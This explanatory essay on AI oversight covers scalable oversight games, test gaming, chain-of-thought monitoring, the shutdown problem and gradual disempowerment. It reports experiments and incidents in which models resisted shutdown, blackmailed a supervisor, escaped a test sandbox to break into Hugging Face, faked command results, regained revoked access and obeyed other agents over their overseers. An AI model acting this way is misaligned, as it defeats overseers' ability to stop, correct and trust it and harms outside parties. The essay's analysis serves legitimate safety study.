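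The ease of checking also affects how much people rely on AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced this overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. The review of medical education reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. A bank may therefore improve its reviews more by making the work easy to check than by hiring cleverer reviewers.

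Most ambitious plans are hard to check. If an AI system advises a pension fund to sell its office buildings and buy farmland, predicting that farmland will earn more over the next thirty years, the trustees can verify the arithmetic and ask a lawyer whether the purchase is legal. But they can't verify the forecast, and most of them will have retired before anyone knows whether it was right. A plan can also fail because it leaves something out, such as a future ban on irrigation, and checking each sentence won't reveal the omission.

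The trustees could buy a little farmland and see what rent it earns over three years. Breaking a plan into stages like this gives people something to judge early. But the plan loses some of its value if the best land sells in the meantime, and three good years are weak evidence of how the farmland will do over thirty.

Software falls somewhere between the proof and the farmland. Engineers can run a program on thousands of examples in a minute, but they learn little about a flaw that appears only under conditions they didn't test.

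### Debate, critique and chains of overseers

Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker judges, human or machine, to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Many of these methods use AI to break a judgement that is too hard for the judge into several manageable ones.

In critique, one AI model looks for faults in another's work, and a person decides whether the faults are real. A trustee can more easily confirm that the farmland plan ignores irrigation law than notice it unprompted. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If one claims that rainfall in the region is stable, the other can point out that the data stop in 2005, and the judge can check this. The method relies on the true answer being easier to defend than a false one, and on the models not cooperating to fool the judge.

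A third idea is to build a chain. People supervise a model slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, they use it to supervise a more capable model, and so on.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight fails as the gap between overseer and system grows. They treated it as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get around it. AI models played both roles against each other, and the researchers rated them with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

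Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of games when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each model also has a general score, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. A model below some level of general ability can't play at all, and above that level skill rises steadily until it may level off. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one has more general ability.

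The researchers then fitted lines to the results of four games and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the overseer.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
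| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is almost no better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, although it makes debate look much safer than the other games. A random player would hardly ever win those games, so their low figures are slightly less bleak by comparison. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

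The wargame had the lowest success rate of the four games, even though more capable Guards did better at it and more capable Houdinis did not. A Guard can improve quickly and still start far behind, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the trend. One result from the code game was more hopeful. More capable models produced more hidden flaws that worked, but those flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard than working flaws from weaker models.

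The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers where a chain would help. For example, suppose the system is 800 points above the overseer, and the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. If the overseer supervises the system directly, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If a chain covers the gap in four steps of 200 points, the Guard at each step is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. All four steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 33%, which is much better than 9% but still too low to rely on for safety.

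Without the 400-point advantage, one jump would succeed 1% of the time and a chain would do slightly worse. The chain therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping for models of equal ability. People who design oversight could try to choose tasks where this is true.

Engels and colleagues also point out that small risks add up. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the total chance would reach one half after 69 generations. At four generations a year, which the 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would allow, that would take about 17 years. At 10% per generation, it would take about 20 months.

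These numbers come from simple games played by models that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model playing a role may behave quite differently from one with its own reasons to escape. Chatbot Arena votes are also a rough guide to ability, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. The study is more useful as a method than as a forecast, because it turns the vague question of whether weak overseers can control strong systems into a curve that researchers can measure.

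The Guards were also all AI models, and people may do better or worse. Recchia and colleagues tested human judges with two simple methods and found no overall advantage from either. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with the help of a GPT-4 model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall, presumably because it also made some of them doubt correct answers.

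In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, and half also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. This is discouraging because a conscientious reviewer would look things up too.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

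Neither experiment tested a full debate, and the model was from 2023, so better methods may still succeed. Replacing people with AI judges won't necessarily remove automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether AI models that search software for security flaws rely too much on a scanning tool's assurances.

### Tests that a model recognises

People who can't judge an AI system's work can test the system before they rely on it, much as a patient who can't judge a surgery judges the surgeon. Bailey's plan begins with such tests. They are informative only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

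In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how oversight might get worse, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. They use "oversight" in a more modest sense than research on debate does, to mean detecting bad behaviour in systems before AI research is fully automated. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that test gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some audits. He points to evidence in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also says that frontier models are increasingly able to game tests in this way.

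A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour to pass. The problem is models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. Suppose that one in ten new models would be dangerous in use, and that a test catches 90% of those and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 45%, and a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. That is about five times the risk, although a passing model's test report looks the same in both cases.

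Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deception by AI models, expects the problem to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Taylor recommends tests that closely resemble real work. Experts disagree about how much to conclude from "honeypots" (staged opportunities to misbehave), even when a model misbehaves in one, because it might have been playing along with an obviously artificial story.

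### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model uses this text to work out what to do, whereas a bank's AI asked to justify a loan refusal writes its explanation after the decision. If an agent splits a £50,000 payment into five to avoid needing a manager's signature, each payment may look ordinary, but a reviewer might find the motive in the agent's written reasoning.

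Taylor and colleagues regard this text as the most informative signal that monitors now have. It is useful partly because a model that can't solve a hard problem without writing down the steps has to show them. A more capable model may solve the same problem with little or no visible working. Developers might also adopt designs in which the model reasons entirely through internal numbers. The experts disagree about whether such designs will become the norm, but if they do, monitors will lose one of their best sources of evidence.

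If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, its written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. The report therefore advises developers to keep the most informative signals out of training, so that those signals remain an independent check.

Without the written reasoning, people can still watch what a system does. That lets them stop an obviously improper payment, but it doesn't show them why an agent recommended farmland. They can also look inside the model, and some developers have started to do this with probes, small programs that look for particular patterns in a model's internal numbers. More ambitious ways of reading those numbers are not yet reliable enough to replace the written reasoning.

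UK AISI says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor's personal view is that current oversight is "Not great, not terrible", and that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught. But the report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties oversight depends on.

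### What to measure

A firm that tests its reviewers with planted errors needs about 100 of them to estimate the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The errors should be rare so that the test can detect lapses in attention. A reviewer who sees 200 good payments in a row may stop looking, which wouldn't happen at the 30% error rate used in the mammogram experiment. The firm should also record how well the AI and the reviewer each perform alone, and how much each missed error would have cost.

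To test a scalable oversight method, researchers need experiments in which human judges answer questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't. They could repeat the questions with increasingly capable models. If the judges' accuracy holds steady as the models improve, the method works over that range. If it falls towards the accuracy of someone who accepts whatever the model says, the judges add nothing. Recchia and colleagues recommend this comparison with deference, a minimal standard that neither of their own two methods met.

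The usefulness of safety tests depends on how closely a model's behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in ordinary use. Developers can estimate this by looking for the same kinds of misconduct in their records of both. To learn how much a model's written reasoning helps monitors, they could give monitors a set of known incidents, with and without the reasoning, and count how many the monitors detect each way. They would have to repeat the measurement for every major model, because the results would soon be out of date. Taylor also wants developers to name the properties that their safety claims depend on and forecast how long these will last.

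People's ability to judge long-term strategy will be the hardest to measure. Researchers can't test it by asking an AI system for advice on how to invest in 1995, because its training data covers what happened next. They could have judges choose between rival plans written by AI systems now and see in five years which judges chose well, but by then the systems will have changed several times.

People can make some decisions without waiting for that. If a bank finds that its reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and limit how much money the agent can move.

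## Would a capable system accept being stopped?

Knight Capital's trading software could not detect that engineers were trying to switch it off, but an AI agent that reads emails, writes programs and plans ahead might detect such an attempt and might be able to interfere with it. Spending limits and kill switches are much less effective if the system they restrain works against them.

### Why a machine might avoid the off-switch

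Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome by Friday. If somebody switches the agent off before it books, the customer gets no flight. Staying on helps the agent do this task and almost any other, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom therefore call self-preservation an "instrumentally convergent" goal, because it is useful for reaching many different goals. If they are right, a capable system may avoid shutdown whatever task its developers give it.

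Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this conclusion needs more support. A system's goals may include respecting what people want. If the booking agent gives enough weight to its customer's wishes, it has no reason to continue once she cancels. Whether it resists depends on how it weighs its goals, which the general argument doesn't establish. Thorstad adds that the argument is even weaker for catastrophes, because a disaster that killed everyone would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

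Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. They compared the goals a system could have and found that, under certain conditions, most of them favour staying on, since a running system has more options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular system will behave. Developers don't choose a system's goals at random, although they have limited control over them.

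Today's models learn first from human writing and then from rewards for useful answers and completed tasks. A model trained this way might stop when told to because it has learned to follow instructions. It might also learn that finishing the task earns the reward. We can't determine from the theory which lesson a given model has learned, but the theory helps explain why designers can't easily guarantee the first one.

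### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues used the term corrigibility for the disposition that overseers would want in a system. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, so a savings agent that wrote a new version of itself would have to give that version a working off-switch.

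The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out a narrower "shutdown problem" in 2024. It requires a system to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, and to pursue its goals competently otherwise. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions because it can't influence whoever might switch it off. The conditions conflict once a system is competent enough to influence whether the button is pressed.

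Suppose a research agent values a full day's results at 10 and the results of a day cut short at 4. Its supervisor has a stop button. If the agent doesn't interfere, there is a 50% chance that she will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. If it persuades her to take a long lunch, the chance falls to 10% and the expected value rises to 9.4, so an agent that maximizes expected value will try to persuade her.

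Developers could compensate an agent for being shut down. Suppose it values a full day at 10 and a shortened day at 4. If they raise the 4 to 12, the agent does best by getting someone to press the shutdown button, perhaps by misbehaving. Both values must be exactly 10 for the agent to have no reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues examined ways to create this balance and found them inadequate, partly because an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working.

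Thornley proved a general version of this result. An agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left unpressed. Most of the conditions are rules of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, notes that the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Patience is one of these qualities. If staying on is worth 1 point a day and disabling the button loses the agent 30 points, an agent that looks a year ahead will disable the button, while one that looks only a week ahead will leave it alone.

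A penalty for touching the button has a similar weakness. A penalty of 100 points deters an agent that would gain 50 by staying on, but not one capable enough to gain 500. Developers would have to keep raising the penalty as their systems improved, and they might not know by how much.

Thorstad tries to avoid Thornley's conclusion by questioning its last condition, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. He also gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and prefers to eat it until told to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its work while nobody objects, and prefer to stop once somebody does. Such an agent would obey an order it received, but it might still have a reason to keep the order from arriving.

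Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run, only about how well they use that time. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions developed so far carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. A bank might gladly accept worse performance from an agent that moves customers' money, but a developer racing its rivals has more reason to avoid it.

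### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the system unsure what people want, so that it can learn from a person's decision to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this with one human and one robot. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or defer by waiting for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead.

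A hypothetical savings agent can move a customer's money into an account that locks it for a year. The move is worth 10 to her if it suits her, but costs her 20 if she needs the money for a house deposit. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the move suits her.

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a customer who always judges correctly, she allows a good transfer and stops a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An agent that cares only about her interests therefore has a good reason to let her keep control of the off-switch.

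A real customer makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, she allows 80% of good transfers and 20% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still more than the alternatives.

Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that the transfer suits the customer, who is as fallible as before. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and deferring to her is worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4, so the agent does better by ignoring her.

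| Agent's confidence that the transfer is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calculates the incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. With the fallible customer, the incentive is 3.2 at 60% confidence, zero at about 89%, and −1.1 at 95%. At 95% confidence, the agent would defer only to someone who erred less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99%, that limit drops to about 2%.

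This is a problem for human authority over superhuman systems. Such a system would often have good reason to be confident, and its overseers might often make mistakes, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. If people can't judge its work, a system that cares about them has less reason to let them overrule it.

Ignoring the customer does her no harm if the agent's confidence is justified, since she gains 1.1 on average. But if the agent is overconfident, say 95% sure when the real chance is 60%, it acts at once and she loses 2 on average, when deferring to her would have gained her 3.2. She could have corrected the agent's mistake with her off-switch, but its overconfidence leads it to bypass the switch.

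Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should study and build agents that are uncertain about their objectives. This would help only under several assumptions. The agent's only aim must be to serve the customer's interests, because an agent with another aim might have no reason to defer, no matter how uncertain it was. It must treat her choice as evidence about what is good for her. Waiting for her decision must do little harm. She must decide freely, but a real agent could describe the transfer in whatever way was most likely to win her consent. An agent that learns more about her every month will also become less uncertain, so its reason to defer may fade even if its designers made no mistakes.

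### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether the leading models of 2025, which nobody had built to play the off-switch game, would accept being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a program to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the shutdown program. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

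Resistance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they made clear that it should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction.

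Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. This result is awkward because developers would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same behaviour and offered a more ordinary explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by asking for the next problem, the models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace them.

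This is evidence against self-preservation as the motive, since a model protecting itself should have resisted more when it learned it would be wiped. But in Palisade's own tests, models resisted more when told they would never run again. The simplest reading is that models were mostly trying to finish the task, and that the description of the shutdown changed how they weighed the two instructions.

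Thorstad doubts that the experiment reveals much about catastrophes. It was one study of one task, and continuing with the maths did no significant harm. Once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from a single model, and he thinks the results for the other 12 could count as evidence that resistance isn't widespread.

He is right about catastrophes, but the experiment still matters to anyone who has to stop an agent. An engineer in a hurry may not choose the best wording. If a company ordered 1,200 agents to stop and each had even a 2% chance of resisting, about 24 would carry on.

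Anthropic gave a model a stronger motive in another experiment that year. Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a later version of the experiment, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. A model that games tests may therefore hide its resistance to shutdown too.

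Later work has not settled the dispute. In June 2026 Thorstad still treated Palisade's study as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. OpenAI and xAI have since replaced the models that resisted most, so the study's resistance rates are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best record so far of people trying to regain control of capable agents, though it was not a test of shutdown. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was told to attack a practice target through one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

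Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, and the agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but those on call said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software store. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July.

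By 8 July a new set of agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and began breaking into the company's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of those systems to having administrator-level control over several.

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another alarm about its own systems. It stopped the test that day, and on 25 July halted all training and use of the model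 behind most of the attack.

From the beginning, people at OpenAI had the power to stop these agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June the on-call staff knew which test was causing the trouble, but nobody ended it until 23 days later. The off-switch worked as soon as somebody used it, as it would have at Knight Capital.

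### What the agents made of it

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The agents showed little sign of trying to preserve themselves. Several ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. In one case, an agent could run an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", which meant almost certainly failing its own task, and it accepted. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable systems will protect themselves above all else. It fits better with agents that had learned to pursue a high score and help other agents.

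Agents also developed commands such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another, and often followed them. When one agent asked on the message board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. These systems could accept correction, but they treated the board as having authority that nobody at OpenAI had given it. Corrigibility requires obedience to legitimate overseers, so an agent that obeys whoever gives it orders is not corrigible.

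In about 7% of the records, agents had faked the results of commands. The agents were testing ways to fool an automated scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. But people use the same records to decide whether to stop an agent, so faked results weaken human authority whatever the agent's motive.

METR's three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but can't rule out that it did.

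Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI partly blames its own training, which had made the main model highly persistent and sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

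In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the attack, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of its earlier rate. As in Palisade's result, clear instructions prevented most of the bad behaviour. This is encouraging, but people have to remember to give those instructions.

### An hour at the AI Security Institute

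Days after OpenAI stopped its test, AISI had its own incident. In 10 of the 122 attempts it ran at a cybersecurity exercise, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Scientific American reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

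The agents had less guidance than those at OpenAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists some of the factors that AISI thinks may have contributed. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what was off limits. Customers can't buy the models in that form, and AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

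On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. As at OpenAI, people took much longer to notice the problem than to end it, so better detection would probably have helped more than a better way to shut the system down.

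### Going too far and refusing to stop

Both incidents involved agents that exceeded their scope, which is different from resisting a stop order. A courier who takes a short cut across someone's garden exceeds his scope, but he resists a stop order only if the owner tells him to get out and he keeps going. An agent that exceeds its scope might still stop when asked.

OpenAI and METR describe people ending runs and cancelling credentials from outside. Their accounts of the attack include no case of a running agent refusing a person's instruction to stop. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent decided to wait in case the service recovered, and another posted on the message board that the credentials no longer worked. The Palisade experiment is much better evidence about whether a system would resist being stopped, even though only a few maths problems were at stake.

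In the OpenAI incident, staff cancelled the agents' access on 5 July, but new agents soon found another way in. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain an administrator's control. Calling this defiance would be misleading, because the later agents may never have known that anyone wanted them out. But withdrawing a system's permissions is one of the basic powers of human authority, and in this case agents regained access after staff had cancelled it.

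*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the shutdown problem, separates an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. An agent could obey an order to stop while programs it had started elsewhere kept running. It could also refuse and be stopped anyway if someone cut its power. People who need an agent to stop should care most about whether it actually stops.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Clearer instructions, solvable tasks and tighter limits on access would make an agent less likely to exceed its scope. Protecting against resistance requires a stop mechanism that the agent can't reach. The July incidents are weak evidence that agents are willing to resist a shutdown but strong evidence that they are able to, because an agent that can escape a closed environment, fake its records and recruit hundreds of others has many of the skills it would need.

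### What would settle the question

A good experiment would give an agent a realistic task, then have someone it recognises as in charge clearly order it to stop halfway through. The agent would need a way to evade the order; otherwise its obedience would prove little. Researchers could tell some agents to pause for an hour, some to switch to another task and some to shut down for good. If agents resisted all three orders equally, they would probably be trying to finish the task. If they resisted only the permanent shutdown, self-preservation would be a better explanation. Repeating the experiment on each new generation of models would show whether resistance rises with capability, which matters more than the rate for any one model.

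Companies could also learn from ordinary work, where they routinely stop agents because an order has changed or a budget has run out. They could record whether each agent stopped when told to. If none of 3,000 agents resisted, the true rate of resistance would probably be below 0.1%. A company that stopped 10,000 agents a day could still face as many as ten refusals a day, so it would need a second way to stop agents that refuse.

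Investigations of real incidents can provide evidence that experiments don't. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances, whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave, and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. If researchers found that OpenAI's training for persistence also made agents slower to accept a stop order, developers would know what to change.

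None of this evidence would expose a system that obeys while it is weak and resists once it expects to succeed. Developers could at least test whether a model is able to defeat its own off-switch, by instructing it to try in a sealed environment and rewarding it for succeeding. If it succeeds even once, the developer can stop it only with its cooperation, but if it tries hard a thousand times and fails, its willingness to be stopped matters much less.

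## Does formal authority survive competition and dependence, and whose authority is it?

Even if an AI system always stops when told to, people may not be able to afford to stop it. A bank that switches off its trading system may lose money to a rival that leaves its own running. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may hesitate to restrict them. The bank's managers and the country's voters would keep all their legal powers, but using them would cost more each year.

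### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose control in this way, without any AI system seizing power. It begins by observing that economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.

People keep institutions in line partly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need them. A coffee company has to pay its workers, who can then buy coffee. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate them and to avoid enraging them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may protect people even more than elections do, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

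AI could remove a government's need to negotiate with working people. Suppose a government raises £1,000 billion a year, of which £700 billion comes from working people's wages and spending. A week-long general strike costs it about £13 billion, so ministers will probably negotiate. If AI then takes over most jobs and working people's contribution falls to £70 billion, the same strike costs about £1.3 billion. Workers still have the right to strike, but ministers can now wait until the strikers give up.

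Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI may make this worse by being better than people at earning those rewards. The damage can also spread from one institution to another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend more on lobbying, and the laws it wins can make it richer still. At the end of this process, people can't control resources or change what happens to them, even if they still vote. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford to live.

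The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can become more independent of their citizens. But Norway has earned vast sums from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. A country that enters the age of AI with healthy institutions may therefore keep them for a long time. The early steps of the argument are plausible, but the last one, from weak influence to destitution or extinction, is much more speculative.

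### Would people notice and resist?

Institutions can restrain one another, since governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both politicians and the public. Economic support can also create a new dependence. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but the state gains economic power over them.

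The tobacco example supports both sides. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, against the wishes of a rich industry. But this took decades, and the public had as much political influence at the end as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will reduce the influence people would need to solve the problems it causes.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. Most of them do no paid work, many live on money from the state, and politicians in rich democracies are still afraid to upset them. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners may be protected because they live among workers, soldiers and officials who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did those jobs, pensioners would lose that protection along with everyone else. Nobody has seen a society in which votes are the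 only protection left, so the example can't show whether votes would be enough.

People could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners compete. A manager who wants to keep his company in business may tell an obedient AI to replace his staff, and thousands of other managers may do the same, although few of them want a world in which people have no economic power. Making AI more obedient doesn't solve this problem, but better advice from AI might, because an AI that worked for a citizen could warn her what was happening and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their possible remedies.

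A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might force a halt while they still could. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI spreads and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Workers have little reason to protest while their pay is rising, and by the time it collapses, their strikes may cost the government £1.3 billion instead of £13 billion.

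Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them. A country that adopted the rules alone could also fall behind its rivals, and G20 governments already disagree about much weaker measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends acting mostly after deployment, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. That seems right, because the danger doesn't come from a single system that could be tested or switched off.

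### Supervising a bank that supervises its AI

In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Jón Danielsson, a director of the centre, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada describe a smaller and faster version of the same pressure in finance.

Economists call bank supervision a principal–agent problem. The supervisor (the principal) wants the bank (the agent) to act in society's interest, but the bank has its own interests and knows more about its business than the supervisor does. The supervisor therefore gives the bank reasons to behave. It can fine the bank, damage its reputation, or make its executives return their bonuses.

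Danielsson and Uthemann argue that letting AI make a bank's decisions creates a three-party problem, in which the supervisor must control the bank and the bank must control its AI. The threat of losing her bonus or career may deter a trader from hiding a loss, but it can't deter an AI system, which has neither. Telling the system to obey the law may not be enough either. They cite an experiment in which a language model told to comply with securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it.

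They also expect banks to find it hard to explain what their AI did. After a bad trade, the bank might blame the company that built the model, which might blame the way the bank used it. If the supervisor can't tell who is right, it may punish the wrong one.

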